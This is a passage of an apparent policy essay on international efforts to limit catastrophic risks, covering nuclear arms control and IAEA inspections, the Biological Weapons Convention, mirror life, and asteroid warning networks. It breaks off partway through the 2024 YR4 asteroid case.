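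The case that Pugwash had influence is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each side to missile defences in two small areas. The treaty rested on the argument that missile defences encourage the other side to build more missiles to get through them, and might tempt their owner to strike first. American scientists put this argument to their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in a smaller study group from 1964 onwards, and most of them did not believe it at first. When the US defence secretary made the same case to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. By the end of 1970 Soviet negotiators were offering a treaty on defences alone.

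Interests had changed during those years as well. The US Senate narrowly approved an American system in 1969, the defences around Moscow were expensive and worked poorly, and a race against a richer rival looked unattractive. These facts explain why Moscow wanted some limit, but they explain less well why it came to treat defences as the thing most worth limiting. The years of argument probably helped to change its view. Evangelista argues that new ideas had difficulty entering the centralised Soviet system, but that the system acted on them quickly once a leader was persuaded. He does not claim that scientists overrode the interests of states. Their influence was also reversible, as the United States showed by withdrawing from the treaty in 2002.

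### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Neither agreement stopped other countries from building bombs. In 1963 Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, was meant to prevent that through an exchange of promises. States without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them and to accept inspections, and they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) agree not to help others get nuclear weapons. Under Article VI, they must also pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith.

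The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These four and the original five held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*. About 90 per cent of them were American or Russian. Nine nuclear powers is far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty deserves some of the credit, as does American and Soviet protection of allies.

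Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the promise to pursue disarmament is harder to check than the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure a state's uranium, but no one measures whether states are negotiating disarmament in good faith, as Article VI requires, and the article sets no deadline. The states without nuclear weapons lost some of their leverage in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and gave up the option of letting it lapse.

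### How inspectors check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, inspects states' nuclear material and plants, and people who want an international agency for AI often take it as their model. A government first declares its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of each plant. Inspectors then compare the design with the building, looking for anything, such as an extra pipe, that could carry material past the measuring points.

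The operator then keeps accounts of the nuclear material. The "material unaccounted for" is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and ends with 118 kg, then 2 kg are unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

Inspectors can check a store of fuel rods by counting them, but plants that dissolve spent fuel to extract plutonium are much harder to check. Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of its annual balance is 1 per cent, or 80 kg. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion from the accounts only if about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg, were missing. That would be enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's reckoning.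 More frequent balances reduce the problem but do not remove it.

The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras. An inspector closes a container with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace, and cameras in tamper-resistant housings record what moves nearby. If the seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again.

Finally, inspectors visit, sometimes at short notice. They compare the operator's books with the state's reports, check randomly chosen items with radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. If four of 100 canisters are dummies, an inspector who tests 25 has a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one. Testing 50 raises the chance to 94 per cent. When the agency cannot resolve a discrepancy, its director general reports to a board of 35 governments, which can refer the state to the Security Council.

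The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb. It sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of that much material. For uranium, the important isotope is uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
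| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months if it is still in spent fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | The same |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Natural or less enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Critics consider these quantities too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kg can be enough. The IAEA's figures allow for material that a state would lose while making its first bomb.

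In Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, says its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and covered over 1,400 facilities.

### What Iraq hid, and what changed

The accounts cover only what a state has declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared fuel in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the Americans had used in the Second World War and most experts thought obsolete. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

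The main enrichment plant was elsewhere, but some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. They had confirmed that Iraq's declaration was correct, but not that it was complete. The agency already had the right to ask for special inspections of other places, but that right was weak in practice. When it asked North Korea for one in 1993, after samples suggested undeclared plutonium, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

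The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main remedy. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its workshops for making centrifuge parts and its trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can swab surfaces for particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away. A state that wants to cheat therefore has to hide a whole supply chain rather than a single plant.

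The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have it in force. Iran applied it under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021. Inspectors' access is also limited, since states can shield commercial secrets and the agency needs a reason to visit an undeclared site.

### One argument for many campaigners

Opponents of nuclear weapons had long disagreed about what to ask for. Some pressed for test bans or smaller arsenals, and others for a full convention with a timetable for dismantling every warhead. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which an international federation of doctors launched in 2007, at first wanted the full convention. It later settled on a simpler goal, a treaty that would ban the weapons at once, whether or not the states that had them signed. By 2017 it had 468 partner organisations in 101 countries.

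An argument about the injuries nuclear weapons cause united the campaign's members. In 2010 the International Committee of the Red Cross, one of Carpenter's gatekeepers, warned that no relief effort could cope with a nuclear attack. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014, at which doctors, climate researchers and survivors of Hiroshima described what the weapons do. The nuclear powers could claim to know best about strategy, but any government could discuss burns and famine. A church, a medical association and a group from a Pacific test site could all accept the argument without agreeing about deterrence or nuclear power. The argument also drew attention to bodily harm to people whom audiences could see and hear, which Keck and Sikkink say networks need.

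The campaign's allies also helped the proposal by taking it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide and no single state could block it. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states did not take part. The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third Meeting* explains that members may not develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, host another country's weapons, or help anyone else do these things. Members must also help victims and clean up contaminated land.

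Keeping the treaty simple held the coalition together but postponed the hard problem of verifying disarmament. A nuclear-armed state that joins must disarm under the supervision of a "competent international authority", which the parties have not yet designated. Members were still calling for work on verification at their first review conference, which opened on 30 November 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

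### Whether the ban changes anything

The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they would never join the ban treaty. They argued that it was incompatible with deterrence, which in their view had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years, and that it would not eliminate a single weapon. Other critics add that campaigners can lobby freely in London and Paris but not in Moscow or Beijing, so any pressure would fall only on Western governments.

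Supporters reply that law can change behaviour by making a weapon shameful. In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025), ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, urges people not to accept nuclear weapons as permanent. The ban has had some small effects, such as the large Dutch pension fund ABP's announcement in 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. The ban may also strengthen the taboo that, according to Barrett, has kept states from using nuclear weapons since 1945, though nobody has a good way to measure that.

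Campaigners' favourite precedent is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which influenced even some governments that stayed outside it. The precedent became less encouraging in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. Fear of a neighbour is also the usual reason for wanting nuclear protection.

Public support has not been enough to make such states join the ban. In a survey of Japanese people by Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog (2020), about three-quarters favoured joining, but Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence and has not joined. Membership has grown slowly, from 73 states in February 2025 to 75 by the review conference, and another 26 have signed but not ratified the treaty, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at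 UN* (2026).

So far, the ban treaty has affected some investors and bound states that had no nuclear weapons. The claim that it would wreck the NPT has little support, because the NPT's recent conferences broke down over other disputes.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A researcher told NPR in *For the first time in decades* (2026) that the treaty also produced more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of weapons. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

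President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and called for a better treaty that included China. The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need for quick talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). American officials met separately with Russian and Chinese officials in Geneva later that month, but no negotiations followed. In late September, Putin's spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday", as Dave DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

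Including China makes it harder to agree on warhead limits. China has more than 600 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, and has long refused to negotiate until they make deep cuts. If Washington wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Moscow insisted on equality with Washington, no set of numbers could satisfy both unless China had none. Moscow also wants any new deal to take account of British and French weapons, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026), and President Macron announced in March that France would enlarge its arsenal.

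Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated the 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that they set out no steps towards limits, although Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the others cut first. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the promise "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible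 results.

Smaller steps look more promising than limits on warheads. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China warn each other before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with both other countries, and China voluntarily gave notice of its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026. Nobody gains from having a test mistaken for an attack, so a warning system needs far less enforcement than a warhead limit.

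### A third failed review

The parties to the NPT review it about every five years and try to adopt a document by consensus, which means any one of them can block it. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia did so over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York in April and May 2026 and again failed to agree. The objections tend to reflect wars under way at the time.

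At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the dispute was over a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, judged that there was no consensus and never put the text forward, so no state had to block it formally.

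Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. The drafts support both explanations. Disagreement over Iran explains why the conference adopted no document, but by the fourth draft negotiators had already removed the call for a successor to New START, the criticism of growing arsenals and the language on no first use. With an agreement on Iran, the conference would have adopted a text that made few demands of the nuclear powers. The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

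### Inspectors shut out of Iran

Iran also shows how much the IAEA depends on access. The agency withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026. By mid-November Iran had allowed inspectors back only to the Bushehr power plant, as Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

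The IAEA's last estimate was that, on 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, this stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, though Iran would probably enrich it further before making a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of such material within a month, but it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

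Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit the next day, but the attacks began that day, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Libnanews' *Iran: IAEA calls for return of inspections* (2026) rightly distinguishes a failure to verify from evidence of diversion. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran rebuilding its damaged facilities, but he cannot confirm that its programme is peaceful.

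Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, has said that Iran will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and Iran's conditions are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Other governments may conclude from the attacks that declaring a site to inspectors does not protect it. Washington and its allies would answer that Iran had been breaking its safeguards obligations for years. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in small technical steps, so that neither side would have to make the first large concession.

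In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In October Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the Council's agenda. They lost because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but either can veto new measures against Iran.

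## Biological weapons and mirror life

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has never had inspectors, and its members have argued about that for most of its history. Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they are looking for, but weighing germs would be pointless because a government could destroy its whole stock before a visit and regrow it from one hidden vial. With enough food, a single bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants a day later.

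### A ban defined by purpose

Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up equipment designed to deliver such agents and may not help anyone else obtain either. The convention does not explicitly prohibit using the weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned, but members declared in 1996 that it covers use as well.

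The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned germs by purpose instead of listing forbidden ones. Vaccine makers need dangerous microbes, and doctors treat muscle spasms with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, so a list would have outlawed medical uses along with weapons. A list would also have gone out of date, whereas a ban based on purpose covers organisms that nobody could make in 1972. But under such a ban, finding a tank of bacteria proves little by itself, because an inspector would have to work out what the bacteria were for. Quantity is sometimes a clue, since testing a vaccine does not require a tonne of anthrax.

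President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers thought them of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States was willing to accept a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore has no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

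### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet government signed the convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed weapons. Estimates of the whole programme's peak workforce run as high as 60,000. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and repeated that explanation when the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980. No government took the case to the Security Council.

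Individuals, rather than formal procedures, revealed the truth. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Soviet programme's laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. That year Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible, went to Sverdlovsk with colleagues. They showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound.

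Routine visits might well have missed Biopreparat's weapons work, since its laboratories had plausible civilian uses. But an outside team able to interview patients' families and map the cases could probably have exposed the Sverdlovsk accident years earlier. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed that, part of the problem was that they lacked assurance of American compliance, and inspections in the United States might have helped. Inspections would not have stopped leaders who simply wanted an advantage.

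### The inspection protocol

The Soviet revelations and the discovery of an Iraqi germ weapons programme persuaded members to try to add inspections. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, states would have declared the laboratories and factories most relevant to the convention, and a new agency would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspected violations.

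In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. One reason was that a drug company's microbe strains and production methods are among its most valuable secrets, and an inspector might learn them just by looking around. The government also had secrets in biodefence, or research on protection against germ weapons. That September the New York Times revealed several classified projects, including one in which a team in Nevada had built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether it could be done unnoticed. The team made only harmless microbes, but the project would have been awkward to declare.

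It also supported the third American objection, that inspectors would find nothing. If a state hid a weapons line in one of 50 declared plants and inspectors visited five at random each year, they would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching the right plant in any year and about 41 per cent over five years. Even then, they might not recognise what they saw. Supporters of the protocol thought a government would find cheating riskier and more expensive if it had to file detailed declarations and defend them to visitors, though they did not claim that the protocol would catch every cheat.

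Developing countries had a different complaint. Article X of the convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, and CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes this promise as part of a bargain in which members give up the weapons. Iran and several other states wanted to end the export controls that Western countries coordinated. The exporters refused, because a fermenter sold for vaccines can also grow anthrax. The draft therefore still lacked general agreement when the United States rejected it, and some governments were probably relieved that the Americans would take the blame.

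Even so, the American decision ended the talks. They ran by consensus, so the delegates who wanted to continue without the United States could not. In December 2001 the United States also tried to abolish the negotiating group, and the review conference was adjourned for a year. The United States has remained a party to the convention.

### Four staff and a working group

In 2006 members of the Biological Weapons Convention gave it a support unit of three people, and in 2022 they added a fourth post. The unit organises meetings and collects members' voluntary declarations about their laboratories. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the convention's yearly budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant and about a fiftieth of what the chemical weapons agency spends.

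The 2022 review conference also set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's seven topics include verification, which had been off the agenda for two decades. The group has drafted plans for two permanent bodies, one to advise members on new science and the other to channel help to poorer countries. It has also drafted plans for a further working group on compliance and verification.

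None of these exists yet. Members hoped to create the first two at a special conference in 2025, but Russia blocked the idea in December 2024, citing its own reading of the group's mandate. In December 2025 the group ran out of time with about half of its report agreed. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events, who sat through the sessions, could not tell whether Russia made constant amendments out of care over the text or to use up time. Russia has also limited every annual meeting of members since 2022 to procedural matters through a dispute about how observers may take part.

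The group made more progress in 2026. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the agreed share of the text rose from roughly 60 to 75 per cent during one week in February. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) puts the share at 93.5 per cent by the end of the August session, counting passages that delegates had accepted only informally. These percentages overstate the group's progress, because it left the hardest questions until last and no state is bound by any paragraph until all states accept the whole report.

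The oldest of those questions is about trade. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licences and regard sanctions as a breach of Article X, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves. Members also disagree about whether the new bodies should need unanimity to act, and whether every verification measure must be legally binding. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two states that had raised objections in recent sessions, but in August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" and opposed letting non-members such as the European Union pay into the cooperation fund.

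The need for consensus makes all of this worse. The Biological Weapons Convention had 189 parties by mid-2025. If each were 99 per cent likely to accept a text, and decided independently, the chance of them all accepting it would be about 15 per cent. The odds are considerably better in practice because governments dislike standing alone, but a single government willing to do so can hold up the rest. The United States did this in 2001, and Russia has done it since.

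The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Even an agreement would be a modest success. The 2027 review conference would still have to adopt the plans, which would cost two to three times the present budget, and the verification group would discuss measures but have no inspectors.

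### The American AI proposal

In September 2025 President Trump surprised the UN General Assembly by promising to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised members to focus on the political opportunity rather than the details.

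The United States gave few details of its proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a veteran observer of the convention, notes that the White House published no plan and that the American delegation held a lunchtime event in December instead of submitting a paper to the working group. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the discussion questions. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not connect the two when he returned to verification in the last paragraph of his remarks. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session do not mention the proposal.

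AI could still help the convention, for instance by comparing a country's declarations with its scientific papers and purchases and flagging inconsistencies. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to. Somebody also has to choose the system's data, and a government would have an easy excuse to dismiss an accusation based on a program that cannot explain its reasoning. The proposal did show that an American president was willing to mention verification in public, after 25 years in which the US government had mostly avoided the subject.

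### Mirror life

Biologists have meanwhile tried to prevent a danger that does not exist yet, mirror life. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, their amino acids, which make up proteins, are left-handed and their sugars are right-handed. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms. Drugs made from these may last longer in the body, because enzymes work by fitting the shapes of other molecules and often cannot break the mirror versions down.

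Mirror life would be an organism made of mirror-image molecules and able to reproduce, and the first example would most likely be a bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating one and published a 299-page technical report in support. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It would have less to eat, but the scientists concluded that a sufficiently robust one might still spread and infect people, animals and plants.

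The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of the 38 scientists had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped. The group estimated that the ability to create mirror organisms was at least a decade away. It did not think engineering would make the work safe, and in a passage quoted by ZME Science it rejected even mirror bacteria with built-in safeguards.

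The case against creating mirror life rests on what biologists know about ordinary microbes and mirror molecules, because no mirror organism exists to test. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (KZ24 News, 2026) reports that British government advisers thought reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting cells. Mirror bacteria could turn out to be harmless, but finding out would require creating them, which the scientists making this case want to prevent.

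### Where to draw the line

Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a panel of outside experts, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, though its views are not necessarily those of UNESCO's member states. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board wants international guardrails in place well before mirror life becomes possible, according to its brief *Mirror Life*. In July 2026, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life anywhere in the world.

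The 38 scientists had asked funders to declare that they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. This could work for a while, because the research would be long and expensive. But every large funder would have to refuse, and in 2026 The Economist was still urging governments to agree to do so.

Hardly anyone in the field defends making a mirror organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass calling it "a very, very bad idea", then explains why prevention is still difficult. Researchers disagree about how much of the earlier work to stop. They disagree most sharply about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the cell's machine for making proteins. It could produce mirror-image drugs far more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Some scientists would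 forbid it. Others fear that regulators who begin by banning mirror organisms will go on to stifle useful chemistry, over a danger that may be decades away.

Their fear is reasonable, and the 38 tried to address it by leaving mirror molecules unrestricted. Prohibiting only the creation of living mirror cells would sacrifice almost nothing of value. But a laboratory could complete every step except the last without breaking that limit, and outsiders might learn of a violation only once the organism existed. An earlier limit would leave more time to react but would hinder medicine more. Screening orders for unusual ingredients, which The Straits Times' article and The Economist both favour in some form, might help detect progress towards a mirror cell without forbidding the work that leads up to it.

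### The comparison with Asilomar

The scientists who warned about mirror life had a precedent in gene splicing. In 1974 leading researchers asked for a pause on certain gene-splicing experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to end it. They agreed that experiments that looked more dangerous would require more secure laboratories, and that researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They postponed a few experiments altogether.

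| | Gene splicing in 1975 | Mirror life in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What scientists could do | Put genes from other species into bacteria | Make mirror molecules, but no living cell |
| Who could do it | A small but growing number of laboratories | Nobody; a few laboratories work on the parts |
| Commercial stake | Slight; Genentech, the first big gene-splicing firm, opened in 1976 | Some in mirror-image drugs, hardly any in organisms |
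| What the scientists asked for | Safeguards, and a delay for the riskiest work | No mirror organisms |
| Who could enforce it | Research funders, and later some governments | No international body |

The small number of laboratories made agreement easier in both cases. Most of the leading gene-splicers could meet in one room, and a colleague who ignored the rules would have been easy to notice. Few had money at stake. Paul Berg, who led the organisers, later doubted that such a meeting would work in a field where many of the scientists had ties to companies. The two cases differ in timing, because researchers at Asilomar could already do the experiments they were worried about and wanted to resume them, whereas nobody can make a mirror cell.

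These conditions help, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because self-replicating nanomachines met all of them in 2000 and the people who feared them never managed a joint statement. The main difference seems to be who asked for restraint. The warning about mirror life came from people who might have built it, and they asked their colleagues to give up one narrow line of research. Joy, by contrast, was a computer scientist telling other fields to stop, and the ETC Group wanted a much broader halt.

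The Asilomar agreement was not binding until 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health turned it into conditions for grants. Companies followed the rules voluntarily, and the agency began to relax them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had feared. Mirror life does not allow this kind of gradual learning, because a first mistake could be irreversible.

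The Biological Weapons Convention does not fill the gap either. It would forbid a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but not one that a scientist made out of curiosity, because that would be a peaceful purpose. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, a voluntary code of conduct, are a model for rules on mirror life, according to ZME Science. In Geneva, the United States supported endorsing the guidelines in 2022, but in August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them.

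A professional norm can fail even when nearly everyone accepts it. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos until safety and public support were established. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the births. Mirror life is much harder to make than edited embryos, so governments have time to pass laws restricting it while hardly anyone would lose by them. Once many laboratories can do the work, the unilateralist's curse will apply, and one researcher who is optimistic about the risks will be enough to create mirror life even if all the others hold back.

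## Asteroid warning and deflection

Cooperation against asteroids has gone comparatively well, partly because one competent space agency might be able to stop an asteroid for everybody. Preventing mirror life, by contrast, depends on every capable laboratory, since a single reckless one could create it. Two small international groups share the work on asteroids and have agreed in advance when each should act. In 2025 they applied those rules to a real asteroid for the first time.

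Astronomers know of 43,227 asteroids that come near Earth's orbit, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). The danger depends mainly on size. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) estimates that an asteroid 50 to 140 metres across could destroy a city, while one more than a kilometre across could alter the global climate and threaten civilisation. Astronomers have probably found more than 96 per cent of the largest asteroids, and they expect none of them to hit Earth in the next century. Most undiscovered asteroids are small, and could kill many people without endangering humanity as a whole.

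### Two groups and three thresholds

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a group of observatories, space institutions and individual astronomers that search for asteroids, calculate their orbits and warn governments. NASA coordinates the network, which had 81 members in October 2025. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) works out how spacecraft could deflect an asteroid. Its 20 members are space agencies and similar government bodies, including those of the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine.

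SMPAG has no power to launch anything. It describes itself as an advisory group that works by consensus and whose members pay their own costs (SMPAG, 2021). The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs is its secretariat.

A working group of the UN's committee on outer space recommended both bodies at a session held from 11 to 22 February 2013. On 15 February, an asteroid about 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. The explosion brought publicity to a proposal that experts had been preparing for years. The full committee endorsed the proposal in June, and the General Assembly followed in December. Astronomers now had an official way to reach every government, though neither body became part of the UN and no state took on a legal duty to deflect an asteroid.

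In February 2017 SMPAG adopted three thresholds.

| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | No limit |
| Preparations on the ground begin | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* explains its thresholds. Issuing warnings at a 1 per cent chance of impact is a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. Preparations on the ground can wait until the chance reaches 10 per cent, because by then astronomers should have a better idea of where the asteroid would fall. Missions need to start earlier, ideally decades ahead, so that one spacecraft can inspect the asteroid before another tries to move it. Fixed thresholds also spare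 governments from having to argue during an emergency about whether to raise the alarm.

### The case of 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile reported a new asteroid, 2024 YR4. Observatories around the world sent further measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which collects and publishes asteroid positions. Three centres, including one at NASA and one at ESA, calculated the orbit independently. According to the *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) began to prepare a formal notice once all three agreed that the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent.

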